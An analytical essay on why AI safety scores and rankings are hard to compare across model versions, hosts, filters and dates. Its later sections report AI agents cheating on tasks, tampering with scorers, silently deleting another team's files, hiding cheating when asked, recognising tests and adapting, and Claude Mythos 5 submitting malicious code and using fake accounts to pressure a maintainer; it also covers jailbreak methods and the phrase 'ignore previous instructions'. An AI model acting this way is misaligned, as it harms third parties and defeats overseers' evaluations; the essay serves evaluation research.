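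The later addenda are more precise because they link ChatGPT's default model to two dates, but they don't list the API name, if any, that returns those versions.

Safety scores may also leave out much of the system on purpose. OpenAI ran the main safety tests in the Astra card without the filters and monitors that surround the model in its products, so the service is probably safer than the scores suggest. In one check, those safeguards blocked 85% of high-risk hacking activity. If OpenAI weakened them, the service could become much more dangerous while the model's scores stayed the same.

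### The highest score from several versions

Anthropic gets only a partial pass for naming the version it tested. Its card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that Anthropic ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot, but some of the dangerous-capability results are the highest scores from several internal versions.

Anthropic did the same in its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5. For chemical and biological risks, it ran automated tests on several snapshots from training and on a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. It then reported the best score on each test as an estimate of the most the model could do.

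Using the best score from any snapshot makes sense for a release decision, because underestimating a dangerous model is a worse mistake than overestimating it. Users may find better prompts than the testers did, or get past the safeguards. On one virology task, Opus 5's best score was 0.802, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. An average over the snapshots could have fallen below that threshold and been falsely reassuring.

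The same figures are a poor basis for a ranking, because the best of several scores is partly luck, as with private variants on Chatbot Arena. If five snapshots are equally able and each score has a standard error of 3 points, the highest score will overstate their ability by 3.5 points on average. The best scores on different tests may also come from different snapshots, in which case no single snapshot achieved all of them.

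On a virology test with images, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56, but Anthropic concluded from other evidence that Mythos 5 was still the stronger model in this field.

OpenAI estimates an upper limit differently, and its method can also change which model ranks higher. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 71.7% on a test of biological knowledge, below GPT-5's 74.3%. GPT-5.4 mini had been trained to refuse dangerous questions, whereas OpenAI had tested GPT-5 mostly without such restraints. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, on the assumption that someone might get round them, GPT-5.4 mini's score rose to 77.8%. The higher figure is useful for judging the worst case, but it doesn't measure how many questions the model answered correctly.

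### One model name on two hosts

Even a correctly identified model can get different safety scores on two hosts if only one of them filters content by default, as Azure does. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20 of 100 dangerous requests, and the filter blocks 15 of those answers. A tester would record a failure rate of 20% on the unfiltered host and 5% on the filtered one. The filter might also block harmless requests, so a lower failure rate alone doesn't make the filtered host better.

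Hosts also store models at different numerical precisions. A host can save memory and money by rounding a model's weights, which is called quantization. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 120 billion weights takes up 240 gigabytes. At 4 bits it needs about 60 gigabytes, but each weight can take only 16 basic values, usually with a scaling factor shared by a group of weights. Small rounding errors can add up and change an answer.

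According to Abraham and Bucknall, Together AI serves OpenAI's open model `gpt-oss-120b` in a 4-bit format and says so, while Groq does not disclose the precision it uses for the same model. Together AI was the only one of the seven hosts to disclose this, which suggests that the others could too. The researchers did not test whether the model gives different answers on Together AI and Groq.

An evaluator who needs an old baseline can sometimes still run it through another host after its developer has retired it. Cohere withdrew its March 2024 Command R model from its own service in September 2025, but Amazon's Bedrock kept serving it until August 2026. Anyone who used it there had to assume that Amazon's copy and settings matched Cohere's.

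### Contract terms on testing

A provider's terms of service may also restrict outsiders who want to check its figures. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine companies as restricting benchmarking. Cohere explicitly forbids using its service for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services to build competing products, which the researchers think a company could apply to benchmarking.

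Treating both kinds of clause alike is strict, because the broader clauses have not stopped outside evaluation. Epoch AI, METR and many academic groups openly publish tests of these companies' models. The broader clauses may still discourage a small group that can't afford a legal dispute. As an example of enforcement, the researchers cite Anthropic's withdrawal of OpenAI's access in July 2025, which they say press reports linked partly to benchmarking. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so this is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university.

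On the scorecard, Cohere has one of the two best scores for transparency but the most explicit ban on benchmarking. Meta and AI21 have the lowest scores but are among the three companies without such restrictions. To resolve this mismatch, Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for testers who act in good faith, disclose their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider.

### Content hashes

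The host Replicate already uses a partial remedy. It identifies each version of a model by a content hash, a short string that a program calculates from the files themselves. Changing a single character in the files produces a different hash. Replicate also keeps old versions available, so an evaluator can:

1. record the hash when testing a model,
2. publish it with the scores,
3. request the version with that hash later, and rerun the test.

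Google could make `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` return the May model because a date in a name is only a label. A hash can't refer to new files this way, because they would have a different hash.

Abraham and Bucknall write that this lets an evaluator verify that the served model is identical to the tested one. That is true only if the host is honest about which files it runs. For a model with public weights, anyone can download the files and calculate a hash, but the answer still comes from a computer they can't inspect. For a closed model, they can't calculate the hash either.

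Hashes would still help with closed models. A company could print one in the system card and return it with every answer, without revealing the weights. If the hash also covered the system prompt and the filter settings, customers would notice most changes made under the same model name. A dishonest company could return a false hash, but that would be a specific claim that an auditor with inside access could check.

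### Why providers change safeguards quickly and quietly

Companies have good reasons to change a deployed system without waiting for a new report. In spring 2025, OpenAI found that an update had made GPT-4o's answers too flattering and agreeable, so it withdrew the update and adjusted the system prompt of the version that stayed in service. Running long tests before either step would have left people using the faulty model for longer.

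The October 2025 update to GPT-5 Instant is a similar case. OpenAI published the update's safety figures 24 days after launch. Until then, the available figures described an older model, though users already had one that did far better on conversations about mental health. OpenAI says it moved GPT-5.4's rules on when to ask for a user's confirmation from the model's training to its instructions partly so that it can change them quickly if it finds a problem.

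OpenAI also keeps some details of its safeguards secret because attackers would adapt to them. The GPT-5 card leaves out some defences against prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in web pages or emails), and the public summary of the safeguards on OpenAI's personal agents omits details from the internal report.

These arguments support withholding how a safeguard works and, in an emergency, publishing after the change, but they don't justify hiding that a change took place. Evaluators could see from a new version number and a date that the old scores may no longer apply, and attackers would learn very little.

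Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, give customers more of the responsibility. They recommend that a company using a hosted model write down the behaviour it depends on, test each kind of risk separately, and adopt an update only if it passes. In a small trial with 25 prompts, code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all the tests one day and failed a security-related test the next. They suspect an unannounced change to the model, but with three to five runs per prompt, the difference could easily have been random. Their approach also requires the old version to remain available, because a customer who detects that the provider has replaced the model behind a name can't decline the change.

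### EU rules after an update

Abraham and Bucknall write that the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them and keep monitoring them after release, and that a 2025 Code of Practice sets out these duties in more detail. As of August 2026, they find no clear rule on which updates require a company to disclose a change or repeat its safety tests. The rules refer to "material" or "substantial" changes but rarely connect those words to a measurable change in behaviour.

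The European Commission's guidelines suggest one numerical threshold for a substantial modification, based on computing power. The researchers point out that it applies mainly to further training. A new system prompt requires no training, so it could change a model's behaviour considerably without coming near the threshold.

They propose three triggers instead:

| What happens | What the company must do |
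|---|---|
| Test scores or refusals shift beyond a set limit, or a new dangerous ability appears | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
| Answers to a large fixed set of prompts drift beyond a set limit | Update the documentation |
| The company changes a system prompt, filter, router, tool or computing budget | Log the change publicly within a fixed period |

Under this rule, the length limit that Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt in April 2026 would have needed at least a public log entry. The October 2025 update to GPT-5 Instant would probably have needed a full evaluation, since its mental health score rose by almost 70 points. The first trigger covers improvements as well as declines, so the rule would have to allow urgent fixes to go live before the evaluation is complete.

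Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical limits only as illustrations, and they expect companies to resist the cost. They also warn that a company could keep its scores steady on the fixed prompts while its model's behavior changed on others. To make this harder, they suggest either replacing the prompts regularly, which would again require rerunning the old model, or letting approved outsiders test the model with secret prompts.

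## Ranking laboratories by safety

Some outsiders already test models with secret scenarios and rank the results. On 1 December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 17 safety tests. One of them measures how often AI agents cheat at ordinary tasks. The results range from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI or Anthropic.

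| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

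Each rate is the average over 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times. A model that cheated in one run out of five in a single scenario and never in the other 24 would have a rate of 0.8%, so small gaps between models mean little. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8%, so luck could explain part of its lead over Gemini 4 Neon but not its lead over Grok 4.7.

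### Versions and dates

Gray Swan identifies models on the tracker's front page by product name and release date, without a dated snapshot or a reasoning effort level. Each chart has its own measurement date. The company says it runs each new release on its tests, but this doesn't commit it to rerunning old models. So far, only 20 of the 78 models on the tracker have a cheating score.

The ranking is too new for its baselines to have moved much, but it already compares models of different ages. Claude Opus 5 dates from July 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra from 17 November. By late 2027, new models will be compared with scores from 2026, and readers will need to know whether Gray Swan has changed the scenarios or the agent software in between. At least one of Gray Swan's other tests, on prompt injection, is already in its second edition.

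As with system cards, outsiders can't verify that the model a company serves today is the one behind the score. Google has redirected `gemini-2.5-pro` to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a customer could look up the wrong model's score. A business that hasn't changed its program is now using the model with the highest cheating rate in the ranking, though the rate in its own software may differ from the one Gray Swan measured.

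### From models to companies

The table supports the claim that some models cheat far more than others in these scenarios, but it is weaker evidence about companies. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, a wider spread than the gap between most companies' best models. Google's Gemini 4 Neon also did better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

To turn model scores into a company score, someone has to decide how much each model counts. For example, company A's customers might do 90% of their work with a model that cheats 5% of the time and 10% with a cheaper one that cheats 60% of the time, while company B has one model, which cheats 10% of the time. A's best model cheats half as often as B's, but A's customers encounter cheating slightly more often (10.5% of the time). Companies rarely publish the usage figures needed for this calculation.

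The order also depends on the hazard. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best on indirect prompt injection, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. Over 15 different attacks, the chance that at least one succeeded was 2.3% for Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. This doesn't mean that 94.3% of the attacks on Nemotron worked. If each attack has the same independent chance *p* of success, then

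*chance of at least one success in 15 = 1 − (1 − p)^15*

and 94.3% corresponds to a *p* of only about 17%. Argon's *p* would be about 0.15%. The ratio between the two models is therefore about 41 over 15 attacks and more than 100 for a single attack. Neither ratio is wrong, but a headline that gives one should state the number of attempts.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that OpenAI's models cheated more than Anthropic's on hacking tasks, the reverse of Gray Swan's order. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives the rates for the five models tested: GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI tested older models than Gray Swan did, on different tasks, so OpenAI may have improved since, or its models may be more inclined to cheat at hacking than at office work. *Every frontier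 AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models would not admit to cheating, so asking them would not settle the question.

The wording of the instructions can matter more than the differences between companies. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three prompts. Explicit warnings cut the average tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when warned, so a ranking made under one prompt may not hold under another.

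Estimates of cheating also depend on how thoroughly someone looks for it. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs without a warning, and contrasts this with an earlier figure of 0.3% from the US standards agency NIST. The two figures cover different models and tasks, and NIST's is a share of all logs, not just successes. NIST's testing centre, CAISI, searched its logs with a language model, while Kouremetis audited all 1,518 runs individually.

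Grading companies also requires evidence about the companies themselves, such as how they handle incidents and whether they give outsiders access. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) does this with a set of indicators and an independent panel that assigns the grades. Its results depend more on judgement, but a laboratory's grade isn't based on the behaviour of a single model.

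Gray Swan has a commercial interest in the companies it ranks. It pays for its public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to developers and advertises that every major frontier laboratory trusts it. A customer might learn from the private tests how to do better on the public ones. However, there is no sign that Gray Swan favours its partners. Nvidia is developing 12 new tests with the company, yet an Nvidia model came last on prompt injection.

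### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

In August 2025, the rival laboratories OpenAI and Anthropic each published the results of running its internal safety tests on the other's models.

| | Models it tested | Newer model missing from the results |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | GPT-5 (released 7 August) |
| OpenAI | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.1 (released 5 August) |

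By the time the results came out on 27 August, both companies had released a newer leading model. The exchange therefore could not show which company was ahead on safety that day, but it was a useful check on the models it covered, most of which people were still using.

When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, the results showed how much a company's standing depends on the choice of model. Anthropic found that o3 behaved about as well as its own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with simulated misuse much more readily. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70% of questions in one factual accuracy test, so they made few false statements but also gave few answers. Whether that counts as safer depends on how the test scores refusals.

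Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models, because filters would have interrupted the tests. This makes sense for studying a model's own tendencies, but it can make the less safe service look safer. If model X gives harmful answers to 20% of dangerous requests and its filter blocks 90% of those answers, users get harmful answers to 2% of dangerous requests. If model Y gives harmful answers to 10% and its filter blocks half of them, users get harmful answers to 5%.

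Each company also used tests it had developed alongside its own models, which may have given those models an advantage over its rival's. OpenAI wrote that the two companies had not aimed for an exact like-for-like comparison.

### Attacks that stop working

A safety test built from known attacks favours models that were released later. Once an attack is public, developers can train their next model to refuse it or add a filter that recognises it. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, told TechCrunch that attackers could once write "ignore previous instructions" and models would comply. Successful attacks are now long, elaborate passages of text and code.

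The table shows a made-up case in which two models are equally easy to attack, but one developer has seen the published attacks.

| | Successes out of 100 published attacks | Successes out of 100 new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40 | 40 |
| Newer model, patched | 5 | 40 |

On the published attacks, the newer model looks eight times as safe. The patch protects people against attackers who copy what they find online, who may be the majority, but not against someone who can write a new attack. GPT-4's improved resistance to the AIM jailbreak in June 2023 raised similar doubts about new attacks.

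Choosing attacks because they work on existing models, as OpenAI did for its jailbreak tests, adds to this bias. An old model's poor score on a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence that its successor is safer.

Letting attackers adapt to each model reduces the problem. Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to break anonymous models. In the competition from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. All the models were attacked during the same period, so none benefited from a later test date, but their developers had had different amounts of time to learn from earlier competitions.

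The research group FAR.AI instead measures the cost of breaking a model's safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes its July 2026 test of four models under identical conditions, which estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or hacking attacks. A patch that blocks only a known way around the safeguards adds little to this cost, because the attacker only needs a new one. The safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had been available since at least March, so the comparison does not show how Google's later safeguards would have performed.

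### Models that recognise a test

Newer models may also behave well because they recognise that they are being tested. In December 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* page summarised a report that OpenAI's newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers.

The clearest example is an accident in July 2026, when AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network. Internet access was on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it.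 AISI reported no real-world harm.

AISI then replayed the situation in simulations with several models and found that newer Claude models attacked less often and more often said that they were in a test (AISI, 2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training made the newer models less willing to attack or the models held back because they suspected a test.

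The overall attack rate can't distinguish these explanations. For example, an earlier model might mention a test in 20% of runs and a newer one in 60%. The invented figures below give the share of runs with an attack.

| Explanation | Model | Runs that mention a test | Other runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Earlier | 10% | 50% | 42% |
| Recognition | Newer | 10% | 50% | 26% |
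| Better training | Earlier | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| Better training | Newer | 26% | 26% | 26% |

The overall rate falls from 42 to 26% whether the cause is training or the model recognising the test. In runs that don't mention a test, the rate stays at 50% if recognition is the cause but falls if training is. An evaluator who publishes separate rates for runs that do and don't mention a test therefore lets readers see which explanation fits better. The method isn't conclusive, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

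Suspicion may also not make a model behave better. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated, and used this belief as an excuse to attack them. If newer models did the same, their more frequent suspicion should have led to more attacks, so the fall in attacks would be stronger evidence of better training. But Mythos 5 also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. Its written reasoning is therefore a poor guide to what caused its behaviour.

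Experiments could provide better evidence. An evaluator could make the scenario more realistic in steps, removing clues that it is a test. If the newer model's attack rate climbs towards the older one's as the clues disappear, recognition explains much of the difference. A developer can also suppress the internal activity associated with recognising a test, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and see whether the model behaves worse. Outsiders can't do this with a hosted model. Records of real use would be the most direct evidence, but serious attacks are rare. If nobody finds an attack in 1,000 comparable sessions, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

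Training on similar situations might also lower a model's attack rate. AISI published its first report on the incident on 4 August, so developers could have used such training for any model they finished after that date. Those models might attack less often in a close copy of the incident but behave much the same elsewhere. Testing them in new scenarios with the same temptation but a different setting would help show whether this is the case.

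Newer models don't always look safer. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. This result is harder to dismiss than a good result would be, because a model trying to pass the test would have no reason to attack. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects it is being tested.

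### Grades relative to a reference system

Some safety ratings grade models against a moving baseline. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, released AILuminate in December 2024. The test sends a model thousands of prompts in 12 categories of hazard and counts the responses that violate its standards. Most of the grades in version 1.0 depend on how that count compares with the count for a reference system, a composite of the best-performing open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

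| Grade | Rate of violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate |

Only the top grade has a fixed threshold. For the other four, a model's grade can change while its behaviour stays the same. Consider a model that violates the standards in 1.0% of its responses, year after year, as MLCommons updates the reference:

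| Reference rate | Model's rate | Ratio | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1.0% | 0.4 | Very Good |
| 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0 | Good |
| 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.7 | Fair |
| 0.3% | 1.0% | 3.3 | Poor |

A developer could improve its model and still get a lower grade. If its rate fell from 1.0% to 0.7% while the reference fell from 1.0% to 0.3%, its grade would drop from Good to Fair.

A relative grade helps buyers see whether a product is as safe as small, freely available models have already achieved. It also gives developers a reason to keep improving, which is the "race to the top" that Kolter hopes Gray Swan's tracker will start. Finally, it cancels some measurement errors. If a stricter judge finds twice as many violations in every system, the ratios don't change.

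The grade is unsuitable for measuring progress because Good grades from different editions of the reference can correspond to very different violation rates. Printing the violation rate and the edition next to the grade would solve most of this problem.

### Rules tied to rivals' releases

Companies also use their rivals as a baseline when deciding what is safe to release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with a published safety policy. These policies generally require stronger safeguards as a model approaches certain capability thresholds, such as the ability to help develop biological weapons. Some also take into account what other developers have done.

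OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers what happens if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that "we may adjust our requirements", but only on the conditions that it first confirm that the risk had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

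Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar clause in a footnote. Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy with one that separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

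Under Meta's framework of February 2025, a model's risk level can depend on what other tools already do. Meta reserves the highest level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model might fall below it because other tools already make that scenario possible.

Supporters of such rules argue that a release matters only for the risk it adds. Suppose the yearly chance of some disaster is 1%, and company A raises it to 3% by releasing a model without safeguards. If company B then releases an equally capable model, an attacker gains little, and the chance rises only to 3.2%. Strict safeguards on B's model would block some legitimate researchers and prevent little harm. The argument is strongest when A has published its model's weights, because nobody can recall them.

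The objection is that small additions accumulate when each release becomes part of the next baseline. If ten companies in turn each add 0.2 percentage points, the chance rises from 3% to 5%, although each could correctly call its own contribution small. A limit of half a point per release would have allowed all ten, while a limit of half a point above the original 1% would have stopped them all, and A as well had it applied to A.

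OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival slows this process but doesn't prevent it. FAR.AI's results from July 2026 show why. If the weakest model costs $200 to break and others withstand attack, a company could keep such a promise by raising the cost of breaking its own model to $300, yet still be far behind the best protection. OpenAI's separate condition about overall risk would have to rule that out, and OpenAI itself decides whether a release meets that condition.

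These clauses also require a company to measure a rival's safeguards, and differences in version, settings and date complicate that measurement just as they complicate public rankings. A rival that hosts its model might fix its filter a week later, which would remove the justification for weaker safeguards. A company that relies on such a clause could name the rival's model version, the test and the date, and set a time to repeat the test, so that the exception ends once the rival has fixed the weakness.
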